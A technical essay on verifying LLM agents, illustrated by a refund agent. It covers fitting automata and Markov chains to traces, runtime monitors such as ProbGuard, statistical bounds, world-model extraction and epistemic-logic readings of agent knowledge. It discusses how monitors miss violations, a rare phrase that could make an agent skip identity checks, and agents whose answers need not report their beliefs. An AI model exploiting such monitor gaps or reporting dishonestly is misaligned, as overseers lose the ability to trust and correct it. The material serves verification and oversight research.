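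For a physical controller, the natural set of inputs to check is all positions and speeds within certain limits. Text has no agreed equivalent. A competition benchmark for medical and chatbot safety starts with a sentence, generates variants with the same meaning, and converts them all into vectors of 30 numbers. It then checks whether a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains the vectors. Some points in the box correspond to no sentence, and paraphrases that weren't generated may lie outside it. The check doesn't cover the language model that converts the sentences.

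The agent's surroundings have no equations either. For physical systems, researchers can sometimes work from data instead, as in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026). For the refund agent, tool contracts like Soteria's can describe the payment service, and the operator can assume that the customer may send any message up to some length. This covers every real customer without modelling how customers behave, but the solver then has to account for an enormous number of possible conversations.

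### Requirements nobody can write down

Even with unlimited computing power, the operator would have to write the requirement in terms of the numbers or tokens that the network handles. This is possible for some rules. For example, a program can check from the tokens whether the model has called the refund tool and whether an identity check for the same customer succeeded earlier. A proof of the refund rule for tool calls would cover conversations that no one has recorded. But a runtime monitor can enforce that rule without any knowledge of the weights, so the proof would add little for the computation it requires.

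The rules that a monitor can't enforce are also the ones that nobody knows how to write as formulas over tokens. "Never promise a refund to an unverified customer" depends on which texts count as promises, and no formula identifies them. The rule also depends on K_a verified, which means that the agent knows the customer is verified. Writing that over the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, would require a formula for the activations of a model that knows this, and nobody has one.

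Existing benchmarks avoid this difficulty. In the competition's aircraft collision problem, the network has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write down when it should advise a turn. Most image benchmarks take an image with a known label and require the network to give the same label to every image close to it, so nobody has to define what a traffic sign looks like. An operator could also avoid defining a promise by training a second network to recognise promises and encoding both networks together. The proof would then show that the agent never sends an unverified customer anything the second network classifies as a promise, but it would not rule out promises that the second network fails to recognise.

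## Inferring a transition structure from observed runs

An operator who can't calculate an agent's transitions from its weights can try to estimate them from recorded runs. The usual procedure is to replace each step of a run with one of a small set of labels, fit an automaton or a Markov chain to the labelled runs, and check a formula on the fitted model. An automaton records which steps can follow which, and a Markov chain also records how often they do.

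For runs that already exist, checking each trace directly is simpler and more accurate than fitting a model. A fitted model is useful because it also covers unrecorded runs, but it assumes that future runs will recombine steps from past ones in particular ways. Each stage of the procedure can make that assumption wrong.

### Fitting an automaton

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds automata from twelve public datasets of agent runs, on tasks including coding, web browsing and customer service. The method first gives each message a label, such as the name of the tool that the agent calls. It arranges the labelled traces in a tree, where two runs share a branch until they differ, and then merges all nodes that end in the same label. The result has one state per label plus a starting state, with an arrow from one label to another if the second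 ever came directly after the first. Finally, it deletes any arrow that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The automata had 7 to 43 states and took at most 110 milliseconds to build. On average, they could replay at least 99.7 per cent of the steps in new traces. They rejected every random sequence and nearly every real trace with its steps shuffled. They were less reliable at detecting a single missing step, such as a skipped identity check. They rejected 61 to 98 per cent of the traces from which Cho and colleagues had removed one step, depending on the dataset.

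Deleting rare arrows is also risky for safety rules. If the agent pays directly after a failed check in one run out of a thousand, the method may delete the arrow for that transition, and the automaton then satisfies a rule that the agent broke. An operator checking prohibitions should skip this step.

A deeper limit is that traces show what the agent did but not what it can't do. Any set of traces fits both an automaton that allows only those traces and one that allows every sequence. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that, in general, no number of positive examples alone is enough to identify the right language. Cho and colleagues therefore aim only to find which labels follow which. For a coding dataset with 51 arrows, they calculate that 693 independent traces give a 95 per cent chance of seeing every arrow, if each appears in at least 1 per cent of runs. If some arrows appear in only one run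 in a thousand, the number rises to about 6,900.

### When verified and unverified customers share a state

Suppose the operator records 100 runs of the refund agent:

| Runs | Steps |
|---|---|
| 90 | check passed → look up order → refund |
| 10 | check failed → look up order → refuse |

The agent obeys the refund rule every time. But merging by the last label puts all 100 runs in the same state after the order lookup, and arrows lead from that state to both *refund* and *refuse*. The automaton therefore contains the path check failed → look up order → refund, which a model checker would report as a violation even though the agent never follows it. A Markov chain has the same problem. The check fails in 10 per cent of runs, and 90 per cent of lookups lead to a refund, so the chain predicts that in 9 per cent of runs the agent refunds somebody who failed the check.

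To fix this, the operator can add the result of the latest check to every later label, which has to be done before fitting the chain. The lookup state then splits into two, and a refund follows only one of them. If the operator fits the chain first and then runs a monitor alongside it, the monitor records that the check failed, but the chain still gives a 90 per cent chance of a refund.

The opposite error occurs if the labels leave out the result of the check. Cho and colleagues label a tool call by the tool's name, so a passed check and a failed one get the same label. Suppose the agent refunds all 100 customers, including the ten who failed the check. Every trace becomes check → look up order → refund. The closest rule these labels can express is that a check must come before every refund. The automaton satisfies this rule, so verification passes despite ten refunds that the agent shouldn't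 have made.

Merging alone can't remove a violation, because it only adds paths. If the labels record every fact that a "never" rule mentions, and the rule is true of the merged automaton, then it is true of all the traces the automaton was built from. Rules with "eventually" are harder to check this way because merging can create loops, which allow endless runs even if the agent always stops.

### Letting a language model choose the labels

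*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that tries to gain administrator access to deliberately vulnerable Linux machines, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines and at most 20 turns per run. A language model proposed categories for the agent's commands and their results, merged similar ones, and labelled every step. The Alergia algorithm then fitted a Markov chain for each machine.

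Alergia merges two nodes only if what happens after them is statistically similar. In the refund example, it could keep the two kinds of lookup apart, because refunds always follow one kind and refusals always follow the other. But it needs enough data to detect such a difference. One of the fitted models had 57 states, and 20 runs of 20 turns contain at most 400 steps, or about seven per state. Alergia also cannot recover a distinction that the language model removed when it merged categories.

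For one machine, the fitted model suggests that the agent always gains access eventually, but twenty successes out of twenty are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. A small language model gained access in 23 of 60 attempts when it received step-by-step suggestions from the fitted models, compared with 1 of 60 without help. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave formal verification of the fitted models to future work.

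### Testing the abstraction

A Markov chain assumes that the next step depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose accepting a fitted chain only if it passes two tests:

- **Memory:** the Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares the chain with one that also remembers the previous state, and penalises the extra parameters.
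- **Timing:** a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps before success.

On 15 simulated datasets where the previous state mattered, the timing test always accepted the chain and the memory test always rejected it. Both tests accepted the chain on all 30 datasets from a true Markov chain.

Given enough runs, the memory test would also detect the problem in the refund example, because the step before the lookup predicts whether a refund follows. But suppose the agent always explains the refund terms between the lookup and its decision. The step before the explanation is then the same in every run, so remembering it doesn't improve the prediction. The simple chain therefore passes the memory test, and it passes the timing test because all runs have the same length, yet it still predicts violations in 9 per cent of runs. If passed and failed checks share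 a label, no test on the labels can reveal the difference.

Tran-Truong and Le also fitted chains to 200 traces for each of seven agent designs and tested them on another 200. The predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. However, they had generated these traces from Markov chains, so the central assumption, that the agent's behaviour is Markov, was guaranteed to hold. They have yet to run the test on real agent traces.

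Cho and colleagues' results suggest that the next step in a real trace often depends on earlier steps that their automaton does not capture. Across five datasets, the automaton left an average uncertainty of 0.93 bits about the next step. A predictor that also used the last seven labels reduced this to 0.73 bits.

### Checking a formula on the fitted chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that follows this procedure and then checks a formula against the inferred structure. The operator defines an unsafe state, such as "the stove is on and the agent has been out of the kitchen too long". The conditions in that definition become the labels, so the labels cover everything the rule mentions. While the agent runs, a model checker calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. The monitor intervenes if that probability falls below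 a threshold.

For a household agent using GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

ProbGuard monitored driving software, which isn't a language model, in a simulator. At a threshold of 0.7, it warned of violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.8 seconds ahead.

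Each chain came from only 30 traces. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence. Driving would need 185 to 1,016 even for a weaker guarantee. They also point out that these guarantees don't cover labels that omit something important. An error of 0.1 is also very large for a rule that something must never happen.

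Rules with a deadline have the problem described above for monitors. For "start moving within ten seconds of a green light", ProbGuard adds a countdown after fitting the chain. The chain therefore gives a car that has waited nine seconds the same probability of moving as one that has waited one second in the same state.

A chain inferred from the same traces can pass or fail a "never" rule depending on how it treats unseen transitions. If it gives them probability zero, it satisfies every prohibition that no trace broke, provided the labels and merging introduce no false violations. ProbGuard usually applies Laplace smoothing, which adds one to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible. If a forbidden transition is among them, it gets a small positive probability even if the agent never made it, and the prohibition fails wherever a run can reach that transition.

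### From a sample to every run

Suppose 1,000 independent runs contain no violation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 violations per million similar runs. In general, n clean runs give a bound of about 3/n. A bound of one in a million would need about three million clean runs, and no finite number of runs can reduce the bound to zero, which a rule about all runs would require.

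The calculation also fails if the runs aren't independent. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 20 conversations with each of 50 customers, and whether the agent breaks the rule depends only on the customer. Then there are only 50 independent observations, and the bound is 5.8 per cent.

Tran-Truong and Le suggest detecting such dependence by repeating attempts at the same task. An agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails at the other half has an overall success rate of 50 per cent. If it attempts a randomly chosen task five times, the chance that all five attempts succeed is also 50 per cent. If each attempt instead had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed 3 per cent of the time.

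### When users, prompts or models change

The bound applies only to runs that arise in the same way as the sample. If one ordinary conversation in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the agent skip the identity check, a thousand test runs would probably miss it, but a fraudster who discovers the phrase can use it every time. Changing the prompt or the tools can also change what the agent does. So can ProbGuard's warnings, which were absent from the runs used to build the chain.

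Cho and colleagues give some evidence on how much the inferred structure depends on the model. Their customer-service traces come from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working on the same tasks with the same tools. One automaton built from all four models' runs could replay every model's runs, which they interpret as a sign that tools and tasks shape the structure more than the model does. But that automaton had already included runs from each model. Automata built from one model's runs replayed 96.2 to 99.0 per cent of another's steps, depending on the domain.

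Predictions transferred less well. Cho and colleagues measured how often a failing run received a higher risk score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The average was 87.7 per cent when they trained and tested on the same model, but 78.6 per cent when they tested on a different one. After an update, an operator can therefore use an old automaton to find new behaviour by checking any steps it can't replay. The operator still needs a new sample of runs, because the new model's violations may be among the few steps that don't carry over.

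### Recovering a world model from competence

Another line of research infers transitions from an agent's choices between goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The paper also gives an algorithm that extracts this model by querying the agent, without looking at its weights.

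The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and with fixed transition probabilities. The agent must always choose the same action given the same history and goal. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The extracted probability of a transition then differs from the true probability P by at most

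√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Longer goals therefore reveal a more accurate model. Agents that consider only the immediate result of an action don't need a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method can extract one from such an agent's choices.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this result and shows how the extraction works. Suppose a payment service accepts a retried payment with unknown probability p. We ask the agent to retry n times and achieve either exactly r successes or exactly r + 1, and to show by its first action which it has chosen. Exactly r successes is likelier when p < (r + 1)/(n + 1), so as we increase r from zero, a perfect agent chooses r + 1 until (r + 1)/(n + 1) exceeds p, then switches to r. With n = 9 and p = 0.73, it switches at r = 7, so we know that p is between 0.7 and 0.8 and estimate it as 0.75.

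Lu and colleagues require competence only at goals that isolate one transition, because uniform competence is too much to expect. A suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal will fail badly at some sufficiently long goal. Their error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n when δ is small. In a test with 20 states and goals of up to 100 steps, the bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 from the earlier formula.

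Their method certifies a transition only after comparing the result with the true probability, which the operator must already know or be able to estimate well. Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer the transitions when the agent performs badly. For example, never retrying a payment is sensible if retries always fail and a mistake if they usually work, and the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal which is true. In their experiments, the agents planned with an explicit model estimated from random exploration, so they were already known to have a world model.

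The refund agent doesn't satisfy the original assumptions because it can't see who is typing and usually samples its output at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such agents, and to agents that are competent at fewer goals. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem doesn't establish what the agent knows or whether it uses the model for planning.

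Even with a perfect extraction, the operator could not tell whether the agent obeys the refund rule, because the recovered probabilities describe the environment, not the agent's policy. They include how often a retried payment succeeds, but not whether the agent checks a customer's identity before paying a refund. The extraction can return the same model for an agent that checks first and one that pays at once, if both are equally good at reaching goals.

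To check the rule, we have to combine the environment with the agent's policy. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) describes the ideal case, where the environment has a finite formal model and the policy depends only on the current state. Together these give an exact Markov chain, from which a model checker can calculate the probability of a violation without sampling. A language model's choices depend on the whole conversation, so an operator would have to query it on every possible conversation to build such a chain.

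## What "the agent knows" can mean for a language model

To check `refund → K_a verified` against a language model, we need an accessibility relation `R_a`, which a language model doesn't come with. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines knowledge for any system that receives information over time, whether or not it reasons about that information. *Reasoning About Knowledge* builds on this definition.

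### Knowledge as available information

A run is a complete history of one execution, including events that the agent doesn't observe. A point is a moment in a run. At each point the agent has a local state, which can depend only on what it has observed so far. The agent knows φ at a point if φ is true at every point, in every possible run, where the agent has the same local state. The worlds are therefore points, and R_a links two points if the agent's local state is the same at both. As in the earlier card game, knowledge then obeys S5, even if the agent never introspects.

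The natural local state for a language model is its context window, the text it receives as input, including instructions, messages and tool results. If the weights are fixed, nothing else about the customer can influence its next output. A database entry becomes part of the local state only when the agent looks it up. If the software deletes old messages to save space, the agent can lose knowledge. Halpern and Moses also consider using the complete history as the local state, so that an agent never forgets, but a deleted message can't affect what the model does next.

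Suppose a customer passes an identity check by telephone and nobody logs it. In another possible run, the context is identical but the customer never called, so K_a verified is false in the first run even though the customer is verified. Now suppose the system writes "identity confirmed" into the context only after a successful check. The customer is then verified at every point with that context, so K_a verified is true. It is true even if the model ignores the line, because the definition doesn't depend on how the model uses its context.

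The result depends on which runs we count as possible:

| Possible runs | No line in the context | Line in the context |
|---|---|---|
| The log is truthful, but some checks go unlogged | a doesn't know either way | a knows the customer is verified |
| The log is truthful and records every check | a knows the customer is unverified | a knows the customer is verified |
| Every customer passes a telephone check before the chat opens | a knows the customer is verified | a knows the customer is verified |
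| Some checks go unlogged, and some lines are false | a doesn't know either way | a doesn't know either way |

A sample of recorded runs can't establish which row applies, so the operator has to argue from how the telephone desk and the log work.

The clause for K_a that we took from Finkbeiner and Siber compares only points at the same time, as if the agent had a clock, but Halpern and Moses compare points at any time. Under their definition, if verification can lapse and the context shows no date, a point one minute after the check can look the same to the agent as a point a year later, when verification has lapsed, and K_a verified is then false at both. Below, we assume that verification lasts as long as the conversation.

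In first-order logic, let ctx(x) be the agent's context at point x. The refund rule becomes

Refund(x) → ∀y (ctx(x) = ctx(y) → Verified(y))

No frame conditions are needed, because equality is already reflexive, symmetric and transitive. With Log(x) for "the line is in the context at x", the rule follows from three premises:

- ∀x (Refund(x) → Log(x)): the agent pays only when the line is there.
- ∀x (Log(x) → Verified(x)): the line is always truthful.
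- ∀x ∀y (ctx(x) = ctx(y) → (Log(x) → Log(y))): the line is part of the context.

A runtime monitor can enforce the premise about when the agent pays. The premise about truthfulness is a claim about the telephone desk and the log, and the last premise follows from how we defined Log.

### Reading beliefs from the model or its memory

One could instead try to find out what the model itself takes to be true. The table compares the definition above with four ways of doing this.

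| Source of the reading | Telephone check, not logged | Truthful line that the model ignores | Does it supply R_a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available information | not known | known | yes |
| Behaviour | depends on the model's guess | same as without the line | only if the degrees of belief are coherent |
| Answers to questions | depends on the model's guess | probably the same as without the line | only if the answers are consistent |
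| Activations | depends on the model's guess | may still register the line | no, only a score for each statement |
| Belief base | not believed | believed, if the software stores it | yes |

**Behaviour.** Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, can predict what a model does. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, such as a stated probability, a decision or a bet. They inferred the degree of belief from some of these outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked a randomly chosen pair of outputs correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

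A threshold on degrees of belief may not correspond to any accessibility relation. Suppose the agent believes whatever has a degree of at least 0.9, and it gives 0.9 to "Ana is verified" and, independently, 0.9 to "Ben is verified". It then believes each statement but not their conjunction, which has a degree of 0.81. No accessibility relation allows this, because if both statements are true at every accessible world, so is their conjunction. We could instead treat every world with a positive probability as accessible, but then the agent would believe only what it is certain of.

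The evidence that the agent believes the customer is verified also has to exclude the refund itself. If we infer the belief from the refund, no agent can ever violate refund → B_a verified.

**Answers.** Asking the model takes much less work, and for the best models in Smolin and Wilder's test, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the outputs. But a model's answers don't necessarily report its beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Suppose developers mark the refund agent's answers against a log that is always right during training. An agent that reports its own belief then gets the same marks as one that predicts the log entry, and their answers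 may differ only later, when the log is wrong.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, in this case to tell true statements from false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements also work on conjunctions and disjunctions, and that they are more accurate on more capable models. For Mistral-7B, they also worked on negated statements for four topics, but barely for a fifth. A probe whose scores are consistent with the logic of "and" and "not" is closer to a belief in the logical sense, but it still scores one statement at a time and doesn't list the possible worlds compatible with the model's beliefs.

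The model's behaviour, answers and activations depend only on its context, its weights and perhaps randomness in sampling, so none of them can reveal whether the customer made an unlogged call.

**Belief bases.** Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) compute the accessibility relation from a stored list of formulas, the agent's belief base. A state is accessible if it satisfies every formula in the base. These formulas are the agent's explicit beliefs, and whatever is true at all accessible states is an implicit belief. If the refund agent's base contains *logged* and *logged* → *verified*, the agent implicitly believes *verified*.

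This gives the standard translation what it needs. If α₁, …, αₙ are the formulas the base might contain, and In_i(x) means that α_i is in the base at x, then

R_a(x, y) ↔ ((In₁(x) → ST_y(α₁)) ∧ … ∧ (Inₙ(x) → ST_y(αₙ)))

The relation need not be reflexive, because the base can contain false entries. It also need not be transitive, because the agent's base may differ at an accessible state, so an operator who wants introspection has to add it. Lorini and Rozplokhas also give entries weights. If two separate records each add *verified* to the base, the agent keeps the belief when either record is lost, and an operator could require this redundancy for large refunds.

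To trigger the rule ¬K_a verified → escalate, a prover has to show that the agent does *not* know that verified is true. Listing what is in the agent's knowledge base isn't enough, because the agent might know more. Levesque therefore introduced an operator for "this is all the agent knows", and showed how to answer questions about such a knowledge base with ordinary first-order reasoning. *A Representation Theorem for Reasoning in First-Order Multi-Agent Knowledge Bases* (Schwering and Pagnucco, 2019) extends the result to several agents. Its method assumes that every call to the first-order prover returns an answer, which isn't guaranteed in practice.

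For a language model, the knowledge base would be a memory file that the surrounding software maintains. A statement that "the agent knows" something would then describe the contents of that file, which the model may not use.

### Logical omniscience

On any reading that uses an accessibility relation, the agent knows every valid formula and everything that follows from what it knows. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to Hintikka's 1962 book.

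Suppose the context contains a large number n that is the product of two secret primes, as in some encryption systems. The factors of n are the same in every run, so the agent "knows" them, even if no existing computer can find them. The rule "the agent must never know the customer's secret key" would therefore be broken as soon as the public key appeared in the chat.

Halpern and Moses accept that their definition attributes knowledge to a processor that isn't aware of it and hasn't computed anything. They mention two alternatives. One counts only facts stored explicitly in a database, and the other defines knowledge in terms of what the processor has the power to compute. They think no single definition is correct for every application.

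### How far models' beliefs follow logic

A model can fall short of this ideal on much easier questions. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports an early example in which Llama 2 70B answered yes both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models on the probabilities of stock returns. In one case, a model gave two non-overlapping ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave 0.8167 for the two combined instead of their sum, 0.7833. Andrews and Sarkar measured how much at least one answer would have to change to make the whole set coherent. The average change ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. Questions linking two stocks or several days made incoherence worse, and irrelevant details in the prompt could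 increase it tenfold.

A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when some weighting of possible worlds produces it, so for most of these models, no weighting matches the answers exactly. However, Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, so the answers came from different contexts. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for probabilities. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which reasoning text came before the question. If we attribute beliefs to a language model at all, we should therefore attribute them to the model with a particular context.

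A model can also be consistent by rarely committing itself to an answer. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, asked four small models whether a conclusion or its negation followed from some premises. Qwen2.5-3B almost never accepted both, but it committed itself on only 7.4 per cent of the examples. TinyLlama committed itself on 79.4 per cent and was inconsistent on every example.

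None of these experiments directly tests whether a frontier model that accepts φ and φ → ψ also accepts ψ. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) come closer in *ClosureBench*, where they gave six models short lists of facts and rules and told them whether missing facts were unknown or false. When missing facts were unknown, the models had to infer only what followed from the list, and their accuracy was between 87 and 100 per cent.

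The models did worse when the list was complete for some kinds of fact but not others, as in a log that records every telephone check but not every email. When a missing fact should have counted as false, DeepSeek V4 Pro was right 62 per cent of the time and Mistral Medium 3.5 57 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right, which suggests that the questions were clear. When the models had to act, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information in 22 per cent of the cases where it already had enough to refuse.

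Models also confuse what someone believes with what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark for this in *Belief in the Machine*, and conclude in their summary that the models of the time had no robust grasp of axiom T, the principle that knowledge requires truth. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false. With "I vaguely remember" instead, the gap was 50 points.

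The models often checked whether X was true instead of answering the question. Telling them not to do this raised accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 per cent, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions. This suggests that the models can distinguish the two tasks but don't do so reliably by default. An agent that must track what a human reviewer believes would need a similar instruction.

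Beliefs inferred from a model's answers can also change under pressure. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), all the models tested in autumn 2025 eventually retracted claims they had initially defended, including mathematical ones, though some newer models took longer to do so. Under Halpern and Moses's definition, an agent can't stop knowing a mathematical truth, because such a truth holds at every point of every run.

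### What K_a is useful for

The best reason to keep K_a is that it shows whether the agent has enough information to follow a rule. Suppose the agent's choice depends only on its context, and it never refunds an unverified customer in any possible run. If it issues a refund at one point, it does so at every point with the same context. The customer must be verified at all of those points, so K_a verified is true. Halpern and Moses use the same step to show that when two generals must attack together, a general who attacks under a correct plan knows that the other is attacking.

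So if refund → verified holds throughout the system, refund → K_a verified does too. The lucky payment that distinguished the two formulas earlier is possible only if the agent pays the wrong person in some other run. This also holds for an agent that samples its output, as long as the possible runs include every choice it might sample.

If K_a verified is false when a refund is due, a better prompt or a more capable model can't make the payment safe. The operator has to put more information into the context, for example by having the telephone desk log its checks. If K_a verified is true and the agent still refuses the refund, the fault is in how the model uses the information it already has.

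But K_a verified doesn't mean the model will act on the information, mention it when asked or draw the right conclusion from it. *ClosureBench* shows models failing to do so with a few lines of text. Reading K_a as a claim about the model is especially misleading in rules about honesty, such as "never tell customers anything you know to be false". Suppose the agent overlooks the log line and tells a verified customer that they aren't verified. By the definition of K_a, it has said something it knows to be false, although it has only made a mistake. A rule against lying needs a measure of what the model believes, such as Smolin and Wilder's, though that measure may not supply a relation for the standard translation.
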